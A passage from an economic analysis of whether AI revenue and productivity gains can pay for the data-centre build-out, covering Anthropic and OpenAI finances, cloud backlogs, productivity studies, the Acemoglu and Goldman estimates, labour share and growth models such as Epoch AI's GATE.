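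This record is a reason to distrust forecasts that revenue is about to stall. It is weaker evidence about 2028, because doubling $100 billion requires far more new spending from customers than doubling $10 billion. Growth has already slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third. The two labs' combined revenue also grew 47% last quarter. At that rate, it would rise almost fivefold in another year, to about $510 billion a year.

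Some of the growth came from better models, which makes it hard to say what "AI at roughly its present level" would earn. Dina reports that Bloomberg's sources credited OpenAI's recovery to new models, steep price cuts and a push into AI agents. If the models stopped improving, the labs would lose one of the things attracting customers.

### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers are mostly businesses, and over 11,900 of them spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. About 250 spent at least $10 million. The company puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year ago now spend around nine times as much. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its enterprise business doubled in the third quarter and now brings in more than half of the company's revenue, 金融界 reports.

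Revenue is still quite concentrated. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that five customers supplied about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $8.3 billion, or $1.7 billion each on average. Nearly half of revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing AI. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found breaking its usage rules. That is about $2 billion of its $33.2 billion in nine-month revenue, which it would presumably turn away if it caught them sooner.

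Much of the rest is pay-as-you-go. A law firm that pays by the token can halve its bill next month by using the tool less or switching to a cheaper model. Price cuts and discounts already reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

### Cloud sales and the order backlog

The cloud businesses that rent computing to the labs are growing fast. Amazon's cloud, AWS, took in $46.0 billion in the third quarter, up 39%, or about $13 billion, from a year earlier. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103%. Ehsan notes that Amazon doesn't disclose how much of its cloud revenue comes from Anthropic.

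Investors watch a second number just as closely, a cloud company's backlog, which is the value of signed contracts for services it has not yet delivered. If a lab agrees to rent $10 billion of computing a year for ten years, the backlog rises by $100 billion on the day the lab signs, but revenue doesn't rise until the servers are running. In mid-2026 the backlogs of Amazon, Microsoft and Google totaled about $1.69 trillion, more than twice what the four biggest spenders plan to invest this year.

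A backlog is better evidence of demand than a forecast, because customers have signed contracts for it. But it is revenue before any costs, and the cloud company usually has to build the data centre before it can collect. Collecting also depends on customers being able to pay, and a few labs account for a large part of the backlog. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion backlog, or some $280 billion. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud. Together, these come to about $400 billion, nearly a quarter of the $1.69 trillion, excluding either lab's commitments to Amazon. The share is rough because the figures have different dates.

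Anthropic's commitments to all its suppliers are much larger, at $900.9 billion by 10 November, nearly all of it for computing and supporting infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Some of the contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money even if it leaves the capacity idle. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) puts the part that Anthropic can terminate, or that depends on conditions not yet met, at about $214 billion. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, lets either side leave on 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

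The hyperscalers' customers have thus committed to years of payments, while the labs' customers have mostly committed to much less. If businesses cut back on AI, the labs would lose revenue within a month or two, and the hyperscalers would be affected when a lab asked to renegotiate.

### Whether the labs can pay without new money

Anthropic can pay what it owes for some time. At the end of September 2026, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and $70.7 billion due over the next twelve months. Its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports.

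As a deliberately pessimistic case, suppose Anthropic's revenue stays at $68 billion a year and its cash costs other than computing stay at about a third of revenue, as in the second quarter. That leaves about $45 billion a year for computing, or $193 billion by the end of 2030. Its commitments up to then come to $451.6 billion, about $259 billion more. The $228 billion from its reserves and the share sale would cover most of the gap, but would run out some time in 2030. This estimate is slightly generous, because Anthropic would have to repay any credit it used and existing shareholders planned to sell about 3% of the shares on offer. But Anthropic could also drop some of the contracts it has a right to end.

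Anthropic could meet most of its commitments for about four years with no growth, but its revenue wouldn't cover them. After the first twelve months, the commitments average about $117 billion a year through 2030. If computing keeps taking 48 cents of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic needs annual revenue of about $240 billion to pay for that, three times its October run rate. It has also committed to nearly $450 billion more after 2030.

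OpenAI, by contrast, expects to spend about $278 billion more cash than it generates from 2026 to 2030, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026). That averages $56 billion a year, more than its current revenue run rate. On its own projections, OpenAI can pay its suppliers only if investors and lenders keep funding it, so its roughly $280 billion share of Microsoft's backlog depends on that funding.

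### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Some of those investors are also suppliers. In circular financing, a company invests in a customer, which spends the money on the company's products. In one well-documented case, Amazon agreed in 2023 and 2024 to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, which has since committed to using up to 5 GW of Trainium, the AI chip that Amazon designs.

AWS records what Anthropic pays it as revenue, and Amazon also records a gain on its stake in Anthropic when other investors value the company more highly. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon booked a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly on Anthropic, which is more than AWS's total revenue in the third quarter. The gain is not cash, and it can reverse. Alphabet, which also owns part of Anthropic, lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter.

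Critics worry that arrangements like this inflate demand. Suppose Amazon puts $10 into a lab, and the lab spends it all on AWS. Amazon reports $10 of new cloud revenue, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. Investors see cloud sales growing and value both companies more highly, so the lab can more easily raise more money to spend on computing. Ehsan makes the milder point that it is hard to tell how much of the demand for cloud computing would exist without the investments.

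Whether the worry is justified depends on how much the lab's own customers pay. If the lab goes on to sell $30 of AI to law firms, Amazon's $10 only paid for the computing before that revenue arrived. Anthropic's customers now cover its costs. In the first half of 2026 its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, after paying for computing, and it spent only $482 million on equipment. OpenAI's customers don't yet cover its costs. It spends more than $2 for every dollar they pay, so roughly half of what its suppliers and staff receive comes from investors, though an operating loss isn't quite the same as cash going out.

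The hyperscalers reply that their capacity is sold out, and Anthropic's accounts support this. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on computing at short notice, at prices it says are significantly higher than under its multi-year contracts. It would have had no reason to do that if there were plenty to rent. Full data centres are therefore good evidence that computing is scarce at today's prices. They are weak evidence about who is ultimately paying, because an AI company can rent computing with investors' money as well as with revenue from clients such as law firms.

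The accounts are also weak evidence of demand for unfinished data centres, because they record what customers paid for existing capacity at shortage prices. No company has yet had to find buyers for several times as much capacity. At Morgan Stanley's rent of about $23 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's computing bill in the second quarter corresponds to roughly 1 GW, or somewhat more if Amazon's and Google's own chips are cheaper to rent. Goldman's six companies are paying for 41 GW in 2026 and 2027. Filling all of it would take about forty customers the size that Anthropic was in the spring, or far fewer if they grow as Anthropic has.

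### How long chips keep earning

The owner also needs chip rents to hold up, and they have been volatile. Nvidia's H100, the chip most labs wanted in 2023, rented for as much as $8 an hour that year and about $2 by late 2024, according to the entrepreneur Eugene Cheah's *$2 H100s* (2024). That drop of three quarters in under two years is much steeper than the 25% a year in the one-gigawatt example. New supply caused most of the fall, since the chips were hardly worn. Computing has since become scarce again. If rents depend this much on how many chips are on the market, the size of the build-out is a large part of the risk to today's chips.

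The premium that Anthropic pays for short-term computing fits this. Owners are accepting lower prices from customers who commit for several years, and one good reason to do so is that they expect rents to fall. The short-term price is therefore a poor guide to what a chip earns over its life. The SpaceX contract suggests that rents may hold up better. It covers the company's Colossus data centres, the first of which opened in 2024, at what appears to be a flat price until 2029. If the original chips are still in use by then, they will be nearly five years old. But either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so the price is firm for only three months at a time.

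The equipment lives that companies assume in their accounts are weaker evidence, because managers choose them. In January 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI hardware was improving faster. In the same month Meta lengthened its assumed life for servers to five and a half years. Alphabet uses six. They buy similar equipment, so the differences come from judgement and from how each company uses its older machines. A chip too slow to train the latest model can still answer customers' questions, so a company with many such customers has more reason to keep it.

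Amazon's statement that its equipment pays for itself in about three years is more informative, because it implies a level of income. At Goldman's cost of $42 billion per gigawatt, recovering the cost of the servers and networking equipment in three years would take about $11.5 billion a year per gigawatt, including the wear on the buildings. Recovering the cost of the whole data centre in that time would take about $15 billion a year. Both figures are far below the $23 billion that Morgan Stanley assumes, and $11.5 billion is almost exactly Goldman's threshold. So Amazon's claim can be true even if its data centres are much less profitable than Morgan Stanley's model suggests, although Amazon's own chips probably cost less than Goldman assumes.

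Amazon can only have observed a three-year payback on equipment it bought by late 2023, before most of its AI spending, so the three-year figure for the chips it is buying now is a forecast.

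## Productivity gains from AI: measurements and economy-wide estimates

Businesses will keep paying for AI only while it saves them more than it costs or brings in extra sales, so their gains limit how much the AI industry can collect from them. Economists have looked for these gains in single tasks, finished products, company accounts and national statistics. So far, the gains have looked smaller in the broader measures.

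### Programmers

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has run two randomised trials with experienced open-source developers. In the first, in early 2025, 16 developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new recruits finished them 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero, so these results alone don't rule out that AI made no difference.

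METR thinks the true gain was larger than it measured. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Others declined to take part, partly because the pay had dropped from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR is redesigning the trial.

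A much larger study has no random draw but follows the work beyond the individual task. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who used every kind of tool, including agents that work unsupervised, produced far more code than they otherwise would have, but not much more finished software:

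| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

New apps also became more common in most of the app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked, but people didn't use new apps any more than before.

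Their explanation is a bottleneck, a step that AI can't do and that holds back everything after it. Somebody still has to review the code and decide what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human attention. A simplified version of their model shows how strongly this limits the gain. If code and human effort start with equal weight, then

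output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If AI multiplies the code by 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. If AI supplies unlimited code, output rises by only 26%. Better code-writing is then worth almost nothing more, and a better AI has to take over some of the reviewing and launching as well.

These figures may overstate the gain if people tend to adopt AI tools just before a busy period, although the similar activity of both groups before adoption makes this less likely. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gain may be smaller. At Microsoft, engineers who adopted command-line coding agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, compared with about 150% more pull requests on GitHub.

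### Other office workers

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked AI use to employment records for 25,000 Danish workers, including accountants, journalists and IT support staff, in 7,000 workplaces. Fortune (2025) reported that they found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. Users saved about 3% of their time on average, according to Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns*, and only 3–7% of the productivity gain reached them as higher pay.

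The Danish study came out in the spring of 2025 and covers chatbots, so it can't show what agents do. It does show how a real gain can fail to appear in an employer's accounts. A worker who saves an hour a week and spends it on slightly better emails has gained something, but the employer has no extra revenue or wage savings to pay for AI.

### The Remote Labor Index

AI agents can now complete some freelance projects without help. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often agents' work on real projects that clients had paid for is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

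A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can take 41.3% of freelancers' income, because the client has to find out which results are good. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an AI attempt costs $30, and checking the result costs $70. If the result is bad, the client pays the freelancer after all. The expected cost is

$30 + $70 + (1 − success rate) × $500

At a success rate of 2.5%, the cost is about $588, more than the client would pay without AI. At 21% it is $495, which saves very little. At 41.3% it is about $394, a saving of 21%.

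The most a client would pay for an AI attempt rises even faster, almost quadrupling from about $35 at a success rate of 21% to $137 at 41.3%. With checking costs like these, AI can improve for years without earning anything from a kind of work and then become valuable within months. This is one reason measurements from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to later revenue. However, the projects in the index have a clear brief and a finished product to judge, and many office jobs have neither.

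### What companies report

Companies were reporting small productivity gains from AI at the end of 2025. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs and other senior financial executives. On average, they thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025 and expected a gain of 3.0% in 2026.

Baslandze and colleagues then calculated the gain a second way, from the changes in revenue and headcount that the same executives credited to AI. The result was only about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. They think the two estimates differ mostly because revenue takes time to reflect the gain. Executives may also overrate a tool they have just bought.

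Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In a PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives, 56% reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and 12% reported both, according to People Matters. Executives' answers may not reflect other workers' experience, however. In a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers, also described by People Matters, 19% of executives said AI saved them more than 12 hours a week, compared with 2% of non-managers.

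Goldman Sachs reviewed the second-quarter 2026 results of the S&P 500, the largest listed US companies. Only 11% of them quantified a productivity gain from AI, and 2% quantified AI's contribution to earnings, according to Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (2026). The companies that reported gains had no statistically significant advantage in earnings growth over the rest. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) does find that firms' AI investment raises their productivity. It attributes the gain to know-how that firms build up slowly by learning to work with AI, which would help explain why the gain takes time to reach earnings.

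Companies' spending on AI is more informative than what they report. The median company's monthly spending rose from $5 per employee at the start of 2026 to $12 in July, and among the top tenth of spenders it rose from $240 to $650, Open Magazine reports. If employers paid $12 a month for each of the roughly 160 million people on US payrolls, AI companies would collect about $23 billion a year. At $650 a month they would collect about $1.25 trillion, more than Goldman's threshold of $474–830 billion a year for covering the data centres of 2026 and 2027. But many of the top spenders probably employ a lot of programmers, and a hospital or restaurant chain is unlikely to find a use for $650 of AI per employee each month with present technology.

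### Official productivity statistics

If AI is raising output across the economy, the gains should eventually appear in output per hour worked. In the third quarter of 2026, US output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Since the end of 2019 it has grown by an average of 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. Growth has picked up since the 2010s, but only to about its long-run average.

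Growth within the quarter was much faster, at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020. The first estimate was 3.6%, so a single quarter's figure can be revised substantially. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year.

AI may explain part of the pickup in productivity growth, but the statistics can't show how much. The pickup began before ChatGPT went on sale, and output per hour also changes with the business cycle and the mix of industries. Carpinelli and colleagues judged in January 2026 that AI's effects on productivity were still too new to assess reliably.

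### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists who want a national estimate sooner than the statistics can give one build it up from tasks. The usual rule, which goes back to the economist Charles Hulten, is

gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy's work affected × average cost saving on that work

Suppose AI helps with tasks that make up 10% of the economy's costs and makes them 20% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 2% fewer resources, or about 2% more output with the same resources. In a US economy of about $33 trillion, that is about $660 billion a year.

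Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. Output per hour usually rises more than TFP, because companies also buy more equipment when work becomes more productive.

Under this rule, automating a task worth 1% of the economy can raise output by only about 1%, even if AI does it for free. The rule is accurate for modest changes but works badly if AI changes most tasks at once. Economists use growth models for that case.

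### Acemoglu's estimate and Briggs's

Two economists applied this method in 2024 and got results that differ by a factor of about 14. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise US productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs put the gain at about 9% in a June 2024 issue of the bank's research. In today's US economy, a 0.66% gain would be worth about $220 billion a year and a 9% gain about $3 trillion.

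Acemoglu started from earlier research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks. He then assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI on only 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. On those tasks he assumed that AI saves 27% of the labour cost. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 14.4%. The result is

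4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

Briggs assumed that AI would automate 25% of all work tasks. Multiplying that share by Acemoglu's cost saving per task gives a gain of 3.6%, so the difference in task share explains a factor of 5.4 in the gap between the two estimates. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the value of each automated task. To reach Briggs's 9% gain, each task has to save about 36% of its total cost, or roughly two thirds of its labour cost. Briggs expects AI to do many of these tasks outright instead of speeding them up, and also counts the output of workers who move into other jobs, including kinds of work that don't exist yet. Acemoglu's figure leaves out these new kinds of work.

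| Assumptions | Tasks affected | Saving in total cost | Gain in productivity | Per year on $33tn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | $0.2tn |
| Acemoglu's saving, on every task that AI could affect | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | $1.0tn |
| Acemoglu's saving, on Briggs's share of tasks | 25% | 14.4% | 3.6% | $1.2tn |
| Briggs, 2024 | 25% | 36% | 9% | $3.0tn |

If Acemoglu is right, the entire US gain would be less than half of the lowest revenue that Goldman thinks the data centres need, even if AI companies captured all of it. If Briggs is right, they would need to capture 16–28% of the gain. These comparisons slightly understate the industry's potential revenue because they leave out sales to consumers and other countries. Other economists' estimates fall between these two or are higher. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used a framework similar to Acemoglu's and, according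 to Baslandze and colleagues, estimated gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, or between 0.7% and about 13% over a decade.

### How the 2024 assumptions have aged

Acemoglu's 23% now looks much too low. It comes from a study of computer vision, AI that recognises images, in which a company had to pay for a system adapted to each task. A general model needs far less adapting, so it is worth trying on many more tasks. By the end of 2025, executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week, or nearly 4% of a 40-hour week. That is close to the 4.6% of tasks that Acemoglu expected after ten years, though executives probably use AI more than most workers do.

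Acemoglu's 27% saving, the average from two early experiments on document writing and customer service, has held up better. Most later studies of single tasks find gains of 15–50%, according to a review that Demirer and colleagues cite. The 30% rise in software releases would cut the labour in each release by about 23%, if the developers worked the same hours. The 180% rise in commits would suggest a much larger saving, but releases are closer to the working software that customers pay for.

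Acemoglu's ceiling is therefore hard to defend. If the finance chiefs are right, a typical firm gained 0.4–0.8% in output per worker in 2025, mostly without buying more equipment, and expected at least as much in 2026. Two such years would reach his 0.66% ceiling. The finance chiefs may be wrong, and some of their extra revenue may have come from competitors, which adds nothing to national output. But AI would have to stop spreading almost immediately for the total gain by 2034 to be only 0.66%.

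There is less evidence that Briggs was right. eWeek's *AI Boom Barely Begun, Goldman Sachs Says* reports that Goldman still expects AI to raise US output per hour by 15% over a decade. This fits the 9% once companies have added equipment in proportion (9% ÷ a labour share of 60% = 15%). Spread evenly, the 15% gain would add about 1.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Official growth of 2.4% is only 0.9 points above the rate of the previous business cycle, and AI can hardly be responsible for all of that increase. However, Briggs never expected the gain to be spread evenly, and slow adoption followed by a jump would also fit the figures so far.

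Both economists assumed AI of roughly the kind that existed in 2024, applied to a limited set of tasks, rather than superintelligence. The Remote Labor Index suggests that this set has grown a lot since then, because an agent that delivers a finished project does several tasks that the 2024 estimates left to people.

### Goldman's $8 trillion

In October 2025 Briggs and colleagues at Goldman used these productivity gains to argue that AI investment was not too high. They estimated that AI would bring US companies extra capital income with a present value of $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion, according to *Don't fear the AI bubble* (Edwards, 2025). Capital income is the part of the economy's income that doesn't go to workers, including profits, rents and interest. eWeek reports that the $8 trillion is part of a total gain of $20 trillion, so Goldman gives capital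 40% and workers 60%, close to their usual shares.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same figures. Suppose AI adds 1.5% to a $30 trillion economy in the first year, 3% in the second, and so on up to 15% in the tenth. The extra output rises from $0.45 trillion in the first year to $4.5 trillion in the tenth, for a total of about $25 trillion over the ten years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, this is worth about $20 trillion now, and 40% of that is $8 trillion.

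Goldman may have used a different method, because treating the gain as permanent and discounting it at 13–14% a year gives about the same result. At a 5% discount rate, capital's share of that permanent gain is worth $29 trillion. So the value depends on the discount rate investors use as well as on what AI can do.

The $8 trillion goes to all owners of capital in the US, and data-centre owners are a small share of them. If a law firm pays $10 for AI that saves it $100 of staff time, capital income rises by up to $100, but the AI lab and the hyperscaler share only the $10. The other $90 goes to the law firm's partners, at least until competitors force them to lower their fees. Briggs and colleagues acknowledged that "the ultimate AI winners remain less clear".

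The margin has also shrunk since the $8 trillion estimate. At the time, Goldman expected the four biggest spenders to invest about $300 billion in 2025. It now expects six companies to invest about $5.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030, or about $5.4 trillion discounted at 3%. To earn even a 3% return, the six companies would have to collect about two thirds of the $8 trillion, and the $5 trillion at the bottom of the range would not be enough.

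Goldman's $8 trillion figure leaves out money that will come from outside the US. It also leaves out entirely new sources of profit and any progress toward AGI, as investingLive (2025) noted, so it is an estimate for AI without superintelligence. It is large enough to show that the US could gain more than it spends, but too close to the planned spending to show that data-centre owners would.

Goldman Sachs' analysts disagree about AI's prospects. Jim Covello, the bank's best-known AI sceptic, said in *The AI Investment Boom* (2026) that the economics were more questionable in June 2026 than two years earlier. He thought AI labs, hyperscalers and the businesses that buy AI had yet to show a return, and that chip makers couldn't go on being the only ones to benefit.

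### PIMCO's sum and the labour share

The asset manager PIMCO approached the question from the other end in 2025 and asked where the AI industry's revenue would come from. It began with $200 billion of spending on servers at $350,000 each, which buys about 570,000 of them. If each produces 2,000 tokens a second and is busy half the time, together they can serve 4.9 billion people a month. That allows each person about 10,000 tokens a day, by the same arithmetic. At $20 a month each, the users would pay

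4.9 billion × $20 × 12 = $1.2 trillion a year

or about 4% of US GDP.

PIMCO then supposed that labour savings alone would pay for this. Employers would have to cut $1.2 trillion from workers' pay and pay it to the AI industry, lowering the share of US income that goes to workers by four percentage points. That share fell by about five points between 2000 and 2010, during the "China shock", when manufacturing moved abroad. PIMCO concluded that investors must be counting on new products and ideas as well as cheaper labour.

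The calculation overstates the required fall in labour's share of income by comparing worldwide revenue with US income alone, although most of the 4.9 billion users would live elsewhere. The $1.2 trillion is only about 1% of world income. But the calculation also understates the fall by assuming that employers pay AI companies every dollar they save, which would leave them no reason to buy AI. If employers kept half the savings, US labour's share would have to fall by eight percentage points.

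Workers' share of income need not fall if AI makes them more productive and their pay rises in step. PIMCO's four points apply only where AI replaces paid work and adds nothing else.

Labour's share of US business output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began the series in 1947. It was 53.6% in the first quarter and has averaged about 55.6% so far this decade, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *حصة العاملين الأمريكيين من الدخل تهبط إلى أدنى مستوى منذ 1947* (2026). On a measure closer to PIMCO's, pay and benefits as a share of all US income, workers received 49.6%, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year 2026 is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which they receive less than half.

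AI has probably caused little of the fall in labour's share, so the fall is not good evidence that PIMCO's four points have begun to appear. In a speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said labour's share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to drop in 2001. AI also hasn't yet replaced many workers. The finance chiefs expected it to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, which would lower labour's share by about 0.2 points, or $65 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together already collect $108 billion a year, about a third of 1% of US income, and some of that comes from abroad.

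The AI build-out may also have lowered labour's share in another way. Open Magazine reports that hyperscalers and other AI infrastructure companies supplied about half of the S&P 500's earnings growth in the second quarter of 2026. Much of that came from hyperscalers' payments to chip makers, which earn large profits with small payrolls. Those profits count as capital income whether or not AI saves its users any time, and they would shrink if hyperscalers stopped building.

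## Growth models of AI that can do most human work

Under the rule Acemoglu and Briggs used, AI's gains can't exceed what the affected tasks cost today. AI that could do most human work would remove that limit, because investors could then add workers by buying more AI.

Today's machines can't do most human work, so doubling a country's capital without adding workers raises output by only about 27% on the usual assumptions. If the new capital includes machines that can also do the workers' jobs, output doubles. Growth then depends on how fast the economy can build computing capacity and what each unit of it earns. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth takes off when each dollar spent on running AI returns more than a dollar of output.

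Whether that condition holds depends on the price of a digital worker. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper for a model of the world economy by the research group Epoch AI, assumes that matching one person at the hardest tasks takes about 10²⁴ computer operations a year, loosely based on estimates for the human brain. A dollar of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 10¹⁸ operations a year, so one digital worker would need roughly $1 million of chips. At the model's starting rates of progress, 28% a year for hardware and 70% for software, the price would fall to about $100,000 in three years. The starting figure could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

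Suppose a $100,000 digital worker produces $50,000 a year after electricity, and its owner spends all of that on more chips. If 30% of the chips wear out each year, as Epoch AI assumes, the digital workforce grows by 20% a year, and faster as chips get cheaper, compared with 0.25% for the human workforce in the same model.

### Bottlenecks between tasks

These sums assume that AI can do every task. Growth economists mostly argue about what happens when it can do nearly all of them. They write output as

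output = A × K^α × T^(1−α)

where K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, T is the total amount of work done, A is the general level of technology, and α is the weight of capital, 0.35 in GATE. The total T combines many tasks, just as the formula for software releases combined code and human effort:

T = (average of Tᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here Tᵢ is the total amount of task i that people and digital workers do. The substitution parameter ρ is again (σ − 1) ÷ σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is above 1, enough of one task can replace another. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and every task is essential, so the scarcest ones limit the total.

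Suppose AI takes over 90% of tasks and does x times as much of each as people used to, while people do the other 10% as before. Then

T = (0.9 × x^ρ + 0.1)^(1/ρ)

and the total work done rises by these multiples:

| Elasticity σ | Substitution parameter ρ | x = 10 | x = 1,000 | x unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 816 | no limit |
| 1 | 0 (limiting case) | 7.9 | 501 | no limit |
| 0.6 (GATE) | –0.65 | 6.3 | 30 | 35 |
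| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | –2.33 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

In the bottom row, AI that does ten times as much work as people did is almost as good as AI that does infinitely more. The same is true of output once owners have added buildings and machines to match.

In the table, displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining 10% of tasks, those tasks would have ten times as many workers, and the ceilings would rise tenfold, to about 27 and 350. So the bottleneck depends as much on whether displaced workers can change occupations, for example from accounting to nursing, as on σ.

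The value 0.3 comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a working paper by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti, who call such essential tasks "weak links". Epoch AI's 0.6 comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour across whole economies. Jones and Tonetti point out that this is different from how easily tasks replace one another. When wages rise, firms also automate more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. GATE already models automation separately, so its value probably counts some automation twice and is too high. In software development, Demirer and colleagues found 0.25.

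Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much output would rise if AI could do unlimited amounts of only some kinds of work. Unlimited software would raise US output by less than 1%, because software is only about 2% of the economy. Unlimited amounts of all the work people do at computers, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by just under a fifth. With GATE's elasticity of substitution (σ), the same formula gives about 87% for computer work.

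Jones and Tonetti think a gain of under a fifth is small, given that it comes from infinite productivity. But in today's US economy it would be worth about $6 trillion a year, twice Briggs's estimate and at least seven times the revenue that Goldman's threshold implies. So even with strong bottlenecks, the gain would be much larger than the cost of the data centres companies are building now, provided that AI came to do all computer work while those data centres were still running.

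### How GATE turns investment into growth

In GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, investment adds computing power, which automates more work and raises output, and the higher output funds new investment.

Money in the model buys chips or pays for research that makes chips and software more efficient. Research has diminishing returns, and both kinds of efficiency have limits. Epoch AI also assumes that rapid expansion is more expensive, because chip factories take about two years to build. Under its formula, expanding the world's stock of AI chips within a year costs 1.3 times the normal price for a 10% increase, 3.8 times for a 50% increase, and ten times for a doubling.

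Some of the computing power trains models, and the rest runs digital workers. More training lets a model do more kinds of task. Once training passes a threshold, each tenfold increase in training automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do them all. For example, if automation began at 10²⁶ operations and finished at 10³⁶, each tenfold increase would automate another 10% of tasks. In the default version, people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to tasks it can't yet do.

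An imaginary planner then divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research. The planner maximizes households' total well-being over time, discounting the future by 5% a year. If more chips today mean more automation and consumption later, the planner cuts consumption now to buy them.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Actual AI investment in 2026 is about 1% of world output, even on Goldman's widest measure. Growth in the model exceeds 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when AI can do 50–70%.

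The formula shows how growth can reach 20% a year despite bottlenecks. With GATE's σ, AI that did unlimited amounts of 30% of tasks would raise the total work done about 2.5-fold once displaced workers had moved to the other 70%. That is 20% a year if the increase is spread over five years, but less than 5% a year over twenty. GATE's growth rates therefore depend as much on how fast automation happens as on how far it goes.

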